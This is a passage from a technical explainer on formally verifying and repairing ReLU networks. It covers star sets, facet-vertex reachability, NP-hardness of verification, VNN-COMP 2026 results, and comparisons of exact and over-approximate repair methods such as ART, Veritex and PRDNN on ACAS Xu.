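Because the coefficients $t$ still refer to the original input, a star also shows which inputs cause a violation. Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. Adding $2x_1 \ge 1.5$ to the right-hand star leaves exactly the inputs in that triangle with $x_1 \ge 0.75$. Doing the same for the other stars gives all the unsafe inputs, which make up 14% of the square. A complete verifier would stop after finding one unsafe input.

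Tools built on star sets often try faster methods first. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, looks for a counterexample by simulation, then tries a rough over-approximation, then a tighter one, and computes the exact set only if these fail. The star-set tool nnenum also uses several levels of approximation but remains complete for ReLU networks.

### Vertices, facets and unsafe inputs

Yang and colleagues store each piece in another way, by listing its corners and recording which corners lie on which faces. The record is a table called the facet-vertex incidence matrix, where a facet is a flat face of the largest dimension. For the small network's input square, the facets are its four sides:

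| Facet | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An affine map moves the corners, but the algorithm can keep using the same matrix. To see whether a neuron is unstable on a piece, the algorithm computes the neuron's input at each corner and checks its sign. It doesn't need a linear program, because a linear function over such a piece takes its largest and smallest values at corners.

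The first neuron's input, $x_1 + x_2$, equals 2, 0, −2 and 0 at the four corners in the table, so the cut runs along a diagonal and divides the square into two triangles. In the triangle with corners $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the second neuron's input, $x_1 - x_2$, equals 0, −2 and 2 respectively. The last two corners have opposite signs, and the matrix shows that they share a facet, the diagonal just created, which in two dimensions means that an edge joins them. The algorithm therefore adds a new corner at $(0, 0)$, where the second neuron's input is zero on that edge, and splits the triangle into the right and top triangles.

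Tracing unsafe outputs back to the input uses the same operation. In the right triangle, $y$ equals 2 at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and 0 at $(0, 0)$. If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the cut at $y = 1.5$ lies three quarters of the way from $(0, 0)$ to each of the other corners. The unsafe inputs in this triangle form a four-sided region with corners $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(0.75, -0.75)$ and $(0.75, 0.75)$. The top and bottom triangles each add a small triangular region, extending to $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$ respectively. The combined region is not convex, so no single convex set could describe the unsafe inputs exactly.

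Listing corners is practical only when the network has few inputs. The input box of an ACAS Xu network has 10 facets and 32 corners. A box around an MNIST image has 1,568 facets but $2^{784}$ corners, a number with 237 digits. Star sets avoid this problem by storing the constraints instead of the corners, but they need linear programs to test each neuron.

### How hard is the problem in theory?

Katz and colleagues proved their NP-completeness result by turning logic problems into networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If the statements have values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then

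$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can add up these values for all the clauses. Asking whether its output can equal the number of clauses is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1 for this to work, but the input region of a network is a box that also contains values such as 0.5. The published proof tries to exclude these by requiring that

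$$\max(0,\, \epsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

lie between 0 and a small number $\epsilon$. At $x = 0.5$ both terms are zero, so the requirement excludes nothing. This is easy to fix, for example by requiring $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ to be zero, which for inputs between 0 and 1 happens only at the two ends.

In 2021, Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in both directions of the original proof. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and simple specifications, so worst-case hardness does not depend on having many layers.

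NP-completeness doesn't determine how fast the running time must grow. Researchers could argue that it must be exponential by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Verification is still NP-complete, and whether P equals NP remains open, but lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't automatically speed up verification, because translating a network's arithmetic into a 3-SAT formula takes far more variables than the network has neurons, which can cancel the gain.

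The number of pieces is an obstacle to exact reachability whether or not any such hypothesis holds. If a network has $n$ inputs between −1 and 1 and feeds each one into its own ReLU, all $2^n$ on-off combinations occur, so an algorithm that lists the pieces one at a time must produce $2^n$ of them.

With few inputs the count is much lower. A layer of $n$ neurons can cut a region with $d$ inputs into at most

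$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

pieces. For the small network this is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, the number of triangles. For the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 neurons and 5 inputs, it is about 2.4 million, compared with $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, on-off combinations. Later layers can cut each of these pieces again, so the total can still become enormous.

### What verifiers can solve now

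The main test of these tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organizers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

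The next year's competition was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools from 11 teams. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks with 245 problems.

| Tool | Regular problems solved | Share | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
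| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 1,639 | 998 |

The winner also solved all 245 extended problems. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques above, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimized slopes. NeuralSAT's design is closer to that of Reluplex because it also learns from contradictions, but it uses over-approximations to rule out cases.

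The totals are higher than they would be if every benchmark counted equally, because 1,080 of the problems come from safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons each. α,β-CROWN solved 90.9% of the remaining problems, but the share it solved varies widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Problems | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
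| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 1,080 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 18 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 177 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 160 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 123 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 8 minutes | 36 |

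ACAS Xu shows the most progress since 2017. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186 problems, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. All three found that the property holds in 139 problems and fails in 47. The first 45 problems in the results appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks, and PyRAT proved every one in under three seconds. The star-set tool nnenum also proved all 139 that hold, but took up to 78 seconds each on the first 45. Newer hardware explains some of the improvement over the hours Reluplex took, but hardly all of it.

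The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these let only one pixel change, which leaves few neurons unstable. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many weights, but α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of their problems. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the organizers of that benchmark had removed every problem that basic bound propagation could solve. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but it also gave wrong answers on other benchmarks. On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights or neuron values are limited to −1 and 1, all 36 solved problems were solved by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

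Another benchmark, Relusplitter, directly tests the effect of unstable neurons. It uses networks rewritten to have more of them while computing the same function. The α,β-CROWN verifier still solved all 120 problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes optimized linear bounds without splitting, solved 52.

SuperSimple's results also suggest how much splitting adds overall. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Across the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. So attacks find most violations, while most proofs need more than one round of bounds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in only 17 of the benchmarks.

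The SAT ReLU benchmark builds networks from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all 100 problems. This doesn't contradict the NP-completeness result, because random formulas of this size are far from the worst case, but it shows that worst-case difficulty can be a poor guide to how hard a particular set of problems is.

### Where exact verification still runs out of time

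Networks from certified training remain difficult to verify at small perturbation radii. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the CIFAR-10 results.

| Epsilon | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
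| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the standard network has a higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT's 65.08%. The wide network looks worse, but verifier timeouts could explain this. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network's true robust accuracy would be 74.61% and the standard network's 72.62%. Even with over 16 minutes per image, a complete verifier couldn't determine which of the two is more robust. At 8/255 there are few timeouts, which fits the earlier finding that training at this radius leaves little slack in the bounds.

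Kaulen made a competition benchmark from 60 of these images, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. They included 18 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, which allowed about six minutes per image, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

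## Does repair work better with the exact unsafe region?

On the ACAS Xu networks, repair with the exact unsafe region preserved the original behaviour far better than repair with an over-approximation. Yang and colleagues, who ran this comparison, attribute the difference to the extra points that an over-approximation adds. Their explanation holds on a network small enough to check by hand, but it is less certain for the ACAS Xu results, because the methods they compared differ in several other ways and later methods came close to the same accuracy without computing the exact region.

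### How a loose bound causes too much repair

Approximation error accumulates from layer to layer, so the worst point of an over-approximation can lie much deeper in the unsafe set than any actual output of the network. A loss computed from that point overstates the violation, so training keeps changing the weights after the real violation is gone, which can spoil acceptable outputs.

Suppose the output of the small network $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ must never exceed 1.5, but its true maximum is 2. The simplest repair multiplies the output by a constant factor, and the largest factor we can prove safe depends on the upper bound we use for $y$. The last column of the table gives the average change in $y$ over the input square, where the original output averages 0.67.

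| Bound | Computed maximum | Largest provable factor | True maximum after repair | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Interval | 4 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

All three repaired networks are safe, but using the interval bound lowers the maximum to 0.75, half the allowed value, and changes the output two and a half times as much as necessary. A loose bound can also trigger the repair of a network that is already safe. If the limit were 2.5, the original network would be safe, but the triangle bound would still require a factor of 0.83 and the interval bound a factor of 0.625.

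Splitting the input region reduces the problem. Three pieces are enough to lower the triangle bound from 3 to 2.5, which raises the factor from 0.5 to 0.6. With squares of width 0.1, the bound falls to 2.05 and the factor rises to 0.73. Splitting can therefore get close to the exact repair without an exact reachable set.

Real training can also adjust each weight separately. If it set the weights on $x_2$ to zero, the network would compute $2\max(0, x_1)$. Intervals are exact for this function, so a factor of 0.75 would be enough, but the output would no longer depend on $x_2$. Image classifiers trained on intervals make a similar tradeoff.

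Even with an exact bound, the repair affects safe inputs too. Only 14% of the square produces outputs of 1.5 or more, but scaling by 0.75 lowers every positive output. With one more neuron, the network could output $1.5 - \max(0, 1.5 - y)$, which corrects the outputs above 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. How much a repair changes safe outputs therefore depends on which weights change as well as on the bound.

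### ART and its over-approximate distance

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, designed a training method for properties that cover large input regions. For each property, ART encloses the network's outputs and measures how far the worst point of the enclosure is from satisfying the requirement:

$$L = \max_{y \,\in\, \text{enclosure}} \; \min_{\hat{y} \text{ safe}} \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert .$$

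If $L$ is zero, the network provably satisfies the property.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small driving network. Its inputs are the relative speed $v$ and direction $\theta$ of an object, and its outputs are scores for "report" and "ignore":

$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= \max(0, v + 0.5\theta) - \max(0, v - \theta), \\ y_2 &= 0.5\max(0, v + 0.5\theta) + \max(0, v - \theta). \end{aligned}$$

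The network must not ignore objects in front of the car that are stationary or approaching, so $y_1$ must be larger than $y_2$ whenever $v$ is between 0 and 5 and $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 2.5. Intervals give a lower bound of −4.25 on $y_1$ and an upper bound of 7.625 on $y_2$, so the computed violation is 11.875. The distance $L$ is the computed violation divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The largest actual violation is 6.375, at $v = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$.

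ART reduces this error by cutting the input region into smaller boxes. Halving both input ranges gives four boxes, and the largest computed violation among them is 9.125. The four boxes cover the whole region, so no real input produces the original violation of 11.875. After 11 rounds of training and cutting, with 76 boxes, the loss was zero.

In the ACAS Xu experiments, ART uses DeepPoly instead of intervals and splits the region into as many as 5,000 boxes before the first weight update. Each round then splits up to 200 boxes, starting with those that have the largest losses. ART halves each box along the input for which the width of the range times the gradient of the loss is largest. It updates the weights using the gradient of this loss plus ordinary cross-entropy on labelled examples, which is included to preserve accuracy.

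### Training on the corners of the unsafe region

Yang and colleagues use the facet-vertex method to compute the exact unsafe region as a set of convex pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so each corner of an output piece comes from a corner of the matching unsafe input piece.

They considered training against the single worst output, as methods based on over-approximation do, but chose to use all the corners. This avoids a search for the worst point, and the corners also describe the shape of the whole region. If $x_{kj}$ is corner $j$ of unsafe piece $k$, the loss is

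$$L_u(\theta) = \sum_k \sum_j \; \min_{\hat{y} \text{ safe}} \lVert f_\theta(x_{kj}) - \hat{y} \rVert ,$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the network's weights. The target $\hat{y}$ lies just beyond the nearest boundary of the unsafe set, so that training moves the output slightly past the boundary and not merely onto it.

For the small network with a limit of 1.5, three triangles contain unsafe inputs. Their unsafe pieces have four corners with an output of 2, counting $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ twice because each belongs to two pieces. The other corners have an output of 1.5. If we multiply the output by a factor $s$, the loss is $4(2s - 1.5)$ for $s$ between 0.75 and 1, and zero for smaller $s$. Apart from the small safety margin, reducing the output further does not lower the loss.

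The output farthest from safety is always among the corners if the unsafe set is a single half-space, such as all outputs above 1.5. Yang and colleagues write that this holds in general, but it doesn't. Suppose the unsafe outputs were those between 0.5 and 1.5. Every corner of every unsafe piece would then have an output of exactly 0.5 or 1.5, on the boundary, where the distance to safety is zero. The loss would be zero and training would have no gradient to follow, even though the network can output 1, which is 0.5 from the nearest safe value. Several ACAS Xu properties have unsafe sets with more than one boundary, so the problem could arise there too, although all the repairs of those networks succeeded.

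A misleading loss can't produce a false proof, because the method checks safety separately:

1. Compute the exact unsafe region for every property.
2. If there is no unsafe region, stop. The network is provably safe.
3. Otherwise, train on the corners for 200 epochs and return to step 1.

Yang and colleagues allow at most 100 of these iterations, and they don't prove that the loop always succeeds.

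The minimal-repair variant adds a second loss, $L_c$, and minimizes $\alpha L_u + \beta L_c$ with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. $L_c$ is the error on training data, so the variant preserves the network's outputs. It does not directly limit changes to the weights, although the formal goal is to change them as little as possible. The basic method needs no training data, which is useful when the data are not public, as with ACAS Xu.

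The 2021 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues instead pairs each unsafe corner with a corrected output and adds the pair to the training data. Its reachability analysis uses an over-approximation called V-zono as a filter, so even the exact method used looser bounds. Its experiments also include HorizontalCAS, a related family of collision-avoidance networks. This version does not compare the method with ART, so the experimental case against over-approximation dates from 2022.

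### Results on 35 unsafe networks

The comparison used the 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate at least one property. Yang and colleagues drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points at random from the input space and labelled them with the original network's outputs. They separated $N_{1,9}$ and $N_{2,9}$ from the other networks because properties 7 and 8 cover very large input regions. In each name, the first index gives the previous advisory and the second gives the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

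| Method | Repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Exact | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Exact, minimal variant | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |

On average, a network repaired with the exact method disagreed with the original on about 13 of the 5,000 test points, compared with about 188 for refined ART. Even the worst exact repair was more accurate than the average ART repair.

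The minimal variant's small advantage comes partly from extra tuning. Yang and colleagues tried six settings for it on each network and kept the best result, while the basic exact method used one setting for all networks and ART used its default settings.

They also plotted the outputs of network $N_{2,1}$, which violates property 2 but satisfies properties 3 and 4. The exact repair barely changed the reachable sets for any of these properties. It mostly changed the fifth output, which in most violations had the second-highest score after "clear of conflict", so raising it was the smallest change that made the output safe. ART changed the whole reachable set, including the parts for properties 3 and 4, which needed no repair. This resembles the result for the small network with a limit of 2.5.

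ART's accuracy also fell sharply at the start of training, in some cases below 20%, before recovering. Yang and colleagues suspect that ART first finds a safe network far from the original and then moves back towards the original answers.

### What the exact region costs

For most networks, the exact method was about as fast as ART, but the two hard networks took one to two hours each.

| Method | Mean for the 33 regular networks | $N_{1,9}$ | $N_{2,9}$ |
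|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 71 seconds | 66 seconds | 72 seconds |
| ART with refinement | 89 seconds | 85 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Exact | 66 seconds | 7,173 seconds | 3,635 seconds |

Two of the 35 networks account for 83% of the exact method's total running time. ART limits the number of boxes and leaves the remaining error in place, so its running time hardly depends on the size of the input region. The exact method has to process every piece, and a larger region usually contains more pieces.

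*Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, presents the method as a software tool called Veritex. It can compute exact or over-approximated reachable sets, find all the unsafe inputs and produce a repaired network. Shaddadi estimates in the tool's documentation, *Veritex*, that repairing the 33 regular networks takes about 40 minutes on a machine with 32 GB of memory. Repairing all 35 takes about 280 minutes on a machine with 48 virtual processors and 384 GB, and most of that time goes into the other two networks. Verifying every instance in the benchmark takes about two minutes.

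### Repairing a rocket-landing controller

Yang and colleagues also repaired networks that control a simulated rocket as it lands on a moving barge. Each network takes nine numbers, including the rocket's position, speed and tilt, and sets the main engine's power and angle and the side thrusters. It has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each. Two properties, one for each side, cover states in which the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to that side and is rotating further that way. In these states, the network must use either the engine angle or the side thrusters to stop the rocket from tilting further.

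These networks learn by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and receives rewards, so there are no correct outputs to train towards. The repair instead simulates a landing from each corner of the unsafe region, penalizes every unsafe action and trains on a mixture of old and new experience. After each round, the exact analysis checks both properties again, because repairing one lander property sometimes broke the other in the 2021 experiments.

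All 15 repairs succeeded, five for each of three controllers, within two to six rounds.

| Controller | Change in average reward | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3% to +8.8% | 302 to 884 seconds |
| 2 | −8.4% to +4.8% | 620 to 1,308 seconds |
| 3 | −16.5% to +8.5% | 446 to 2,633 seconds |

Performance improved in 11 of the 15 repairs. Yang and colleagues call the losses in the other four trivial, but that description is hard to accept for a drop of 16.5%. The experiment shows that the exact region can guide repair when there are no labels, but it doesn't include a comparison with an over-approximating method.

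### Is exactness the reason?

In the ACAS Xu comparison, the exact method's networks clearly stayed closer to the originals. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that over-approximation caused the difference, and some of the evidence supports this.

The cleanest test compares ART with and without refinement, since the rest of the method stays the same. In the 2022 comparison, refinement raised mean accuracy from 94.87% to 96.23%. Lin and colleagues found a larger effect on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide and must satisfy 500 properties. The original network satisfied 328 of them with 99.87% accuracy. With ART, the network satisfied 420 properties with 86.3% accuracy when refinement was off, and 481 with 96.83% accuracy when it was on. The tighter bounds from refinement improved both safety and accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts.

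In another set of results, however, both ends of ART's accuracy range are lower with refinement. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) quotes accuracies from a later paper about Veritex, which range from 89.08% to 98.06% without refinement and from 88.82% to 95.85% with it. The effect of refinement on ACAS Xu may therefore be smaller than the difference between sets of runs.

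Lin and colleagues also applied refined ART to the nine ACAS Xu networks that were already safe, to measure how much the method reduces accuracy. Mean accuracy afterwards was 96.25%, compared with 96.10% for the unsafe networks, so accuracy fell by nearly four percentage points even where there was no violation to remove. Loose bounds could explain this drop, because a safe network can have a positive loss until the boxes are small enough. But training on only 10,000 sampled points could also have caused part of it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

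ART and the exact method differ in more than their bounds. ART reduces a worst-case distance for each box while also training on labels, whereas the basic exact method reduces the distances of many corners and uses no labels. ART stops when DeepPoly can prove the property, so the weights must make the network easy to verify as well as safe. The exact method can stop as soon as the network is safe, even if its safety is hard to prove. Some of ART's lost accuracy may therefore come from the restrictions that make a network easy to verify, which certified image classifiers also face. One could train on a loose bound and use a complete verifier to decide when to stop.

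The accuracy measure also favours small changes, because its labels are the original network's answers. A correct repair therefore counts as an error wherever the original was unsafe. Lin and colleagues noticed this, so they measured how much accuracy ART loses on the safe networks. The effect on the comparison is probably small, since some repaired networks still agreed with the original on every test point. But accuracy here means only how closely a network matches the original, not how good its advice to aircraft is.

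None of these experiments ran Wong and Kolter's method or DiffAI. The closest substitute is ART without refinement, which Lin and colleagues liken to DiffAI, though it uses a different abstract domain. None of the papers discussed here reports a direct test of the hypothesis, which would keep the loss, the starting weights and the training settings fixed and change only how the unsafe region is computed.

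### Later repairs without the exact region

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies methods that use individual unsafe inputs. A verifier finds an input that violates the property, training removes that violation, and the verifier runs again until it finds no more. Depending on the variant, this repaired 28 to 34 ACAS Xu cases, with a median accuracy of 99.5% to 99.6% relative to the original networks. The exact method's mean was only slightly higher, at 99.74%, but a median doesn't reflect the worst cases, and the exact method completed all 35 of its repairs.

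They also tested whether it helps to find the worst violation each time. Training on the worst one often needed fewer rounds, but finding it took so long that stopping at the first violation was usually faster overall. If even the worst violation is rarely worth the extra time, computing the whole unsafe region is hard to justify on networks where single counterexamples are enough. In Lin and colleagues' tests on eight networks, however, training on counterexamples usually failed to enforce the properties and sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. The later results suggest that this failure was due to the particular training procedure rather than the use of counterexamples.

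Liang and colleagues replaced the verifier with random sampling. Their method, BIRDNN, draws inputs from the region where violations occur and sorts them into safe and unsafe. It gives each unsafe input a new target output, based on the most similar outputs of the safe inputs, and retrains the network. They compared it with Veritex on one easy network and the two hard ones. Each completed repair scored 100% on the test samples.

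| Network | Veritex | BIRDNN |
|---|---|---|
| $N_{3,3}$ | 5.0 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| $N_{1,9}$ | over 3 hours | 175 seconds |
| $N_{2,9}$ | 2,167 seconds | 87 seconds |

(For $N_{1,9}$, the Veritex run reached the time limit. Liang and colleagues list the 100% accuracy and the time of 11,251 seconds that the tool's developers had reported.)

BIRDNN gives only a probabilistic guarantee. If 5,000 random tests all pass, one can be 95% confident that less than about 0.06% of the sampled region is unsafe, but the network may still have a thin unsafe region. A complete verifier could then check whether it does, which takes only minutes for ACAS Xu. Repairs to networks of this size can therefore be proved safe without computing the full unsafe region.

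## What other repairs come with a proof?

A repair can come with a proof even if nobody computes the exact unsafe region, but methods that need less computation usually prove less. Some guarantee the right output only on a list of inputs, and others on lines, flat slices or small regions around chosen inputs. A repair's effect on the rest of the input space depends on which part of the network it changes.

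| Repair | What the proof covers | What can go wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to one layer | A list of inputs | Any other output can change |
| Loop of verification and repair, if it ends | The whole property | Outputs outside the property's region can change |
| One layer, with on-off patterns frozen | A list of inputs, or regions of one or two dimensions | The output can jump |
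| Added local patch | The linear pieces that contain the faulty inputs | The network grows, and the output is steep around the patch |
| New weights chosen through relaxed bounds | Regions around chosen inputs | Loose bounds cause unnecessary changes |

### The smallest change to one layer

A verifier normally keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, instead fix the inputs and use the verifier to search for weights. If only one layer may change, the values entering that layer are known for each fixed input. The weight changes can then be treated as the input, and the remaining layers form an ordinary network that a verifier can analyse. Repeating the search with different limits on the size of the change finds the smallest change that works, to within a small tolerance.

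Each listed input needs its own copy of the network, so the search soon becomes slow. Changing the last layer is much easier because no ReLU follows it. Minimizing the largest change to any weight is then a linear program. In the paper's example, the last hidden layer has values 0 and 2, the outputs are −2 and 2, and the first output should be at least as large as the second. The best solution raises one weight by 1 and lowers another by 1, which brings both outputs to 0.

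Goldberger and colleagues tested this on watermarks, which are secret inputs that a vendor trains a network to label unexpectedly so it can later recognize copies. Their MNIST network had 150 hidden neurons and 100 watermarks. They looked for the smallest change to the last layer that would give chosen watermarks a different label.

| Watermarks removed | Mean accuracy, minimizing the largest change | Mean accuracy, minimizing the total change |
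|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | – |

The method removed every targeted watermark, but removing all 100 left the network worse than guessing. Every input passes through the last layer, so even the smallest possible change to that layer's weights can greatly change the network's behaviour. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) later extended the idea to changes in several layers. Its tool also starts from a set of inputs on which the network is known to err.

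### When must the counterexample loop end?

To make a network satisfy a property over a whole region, Goldberger and colleagues use their method in a counterexample-guided repair loop, where each repair must correct all the violations the verifier has found so far. Each repair handles only finitely many points, but if the loop ends, the last verification proves the property for the whole region.

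They tried it on an ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, which allows only "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The first two repairs each changed a single weight, and the third changed two. They stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. The counterexamples were fairly far apart, so the violation was not confined to one small spot.

A loop like this can run forever even on a simple model. Suppose the output is $y = x - \theta$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\theta$ starts at 0, and the property requires $y \le 0$ for every $x$. The property holds only if $\theta \ge 1$. If the verifier always returns the input halfway between $\theta$ and 1, and the repair makes the smallest change that corrects it, then $\theta$ becomes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, without ever reaching 1. If the verifier instead returns the worst violation, $x = 1$,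 one repair is enough.

For models that are linear in their input, the loop always ends if each check returns the worst violation and the input region has finitely many corners. The worst violation of a linear requirement can be found at a corner, and a corrected corner stays corrected because every later repair must also satisfy the requirement there, so the loop eventually runs out of corners. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for several such simple models and showed that it need not end in a more general setting. It is not known whether the loop must end for neural networks. The corner argument fails for them because changing the weights also moves the boundaries between the network's linear pieces, so there is no fixed list of corners.

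The simple model also suggests why stopping at the first violation was usually faster in practice than searching for the worst one. If every repair overshoots by just 0.01, the halfway verifier finishes after six rounds. Training that moves outputs slightly past the boundary has a similar effect.

The loop also doesn't specify which weights to change. VeRe, a method from 2024, uses linear relaxation to choose them. The relaxation bounds the violation by a linear function of the neurons' values, which gives an estimate of how much changing each neuron could help. VeRe then adjusts the parameters of the neurons with the highest estimates. This selection doesn't prove that the adjusted network is safe, so a guarantee for a whole region still requires a final verification.

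### Separating activation from value

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) changes the network's architecture to avoid the problem of moving boundaries between linear pieces. In an ordinary ReLU network, a weight helps determine both which neurons are on and what the output is, given which neurons are on. In one of the paper's examples, raising one weight from 1 to 2 changed the slope of a linear piece and also moved the edge of that piece from 1 to 0.5.

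The PRDNN method makes two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output, but each of its neurons is on or off according to the activation copy, regardless of its own input. The two copies start with the same weights, so the output is initially unchanged. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy.

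For a fixed input $x$, the on-off pattern now stays the same during the repair, so the output depends linearly on the changes $\Delta$ to that layer:

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x \Delta .$$

The matrix $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's weights. This formula is exact here, though in an ordinary network it is only an approximation. A requirement such as "the score for squirrel is the highest" becomes a set of linear inequalities in $\Delta$, and a linear program finds the smallest $\Delta$ that satisfies them for all listed inputs. If none exists, the solver proves that no change to that layer of the value copy can meet the requirements. If two layers changed at once, their changes would multiply each other and the problem would no longer be linear.

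A whole region can be reduced to points because the repair doesn't move the linear pieces. The repaired network is still linear on each piece, so if its outputs satisfy a set of linear inequalities at the piece's corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points, they satisfy them everywhere on the piece.

For the small network $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, the linear pieces are the four triangles. They have 12 key points, counting a shared corner once for each triangle it belongs to. If the output must not exceed 1.5 and the repair may change the first layer, one of the smallest possible changes lowers the weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 in both neurons.

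| Triangle | Original output | Repaired output | New maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | $2x_1$ | $x_1$ | 1 |
| Top | $x_1 + x_2$ | $0.5x_1 + x_2$ | 1.5 |
| Bottom | $x_1 - x_2$ | $0.5x_1 - x_2$ | 1.5 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repaired network is safe on the whole square, but its output now jumps. Near the corner $(1, 1)$ it is about 1 in the right triangle and about 1.5 in the top one. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so it can't compute this function.

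Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired three networks. For the photographs, the table gives results for the best layer. For the digits, they tried two layers, and the table gives results for the one farther from the output.

| Network | Weights | What the proof covers | Side effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs | 727,626 | 752 difficult photographs | 5.3 points lower accuracy on ordinary photographs | 8.5 minutes |
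| MNIST digits | 88,010 | 100 lines from a clean image to a foggy one | 2.4 points lower accuracy on clean images | 11 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | Ten flat slices of property 8 | None of 5,466 correct test points became wrong | 21 seconds |

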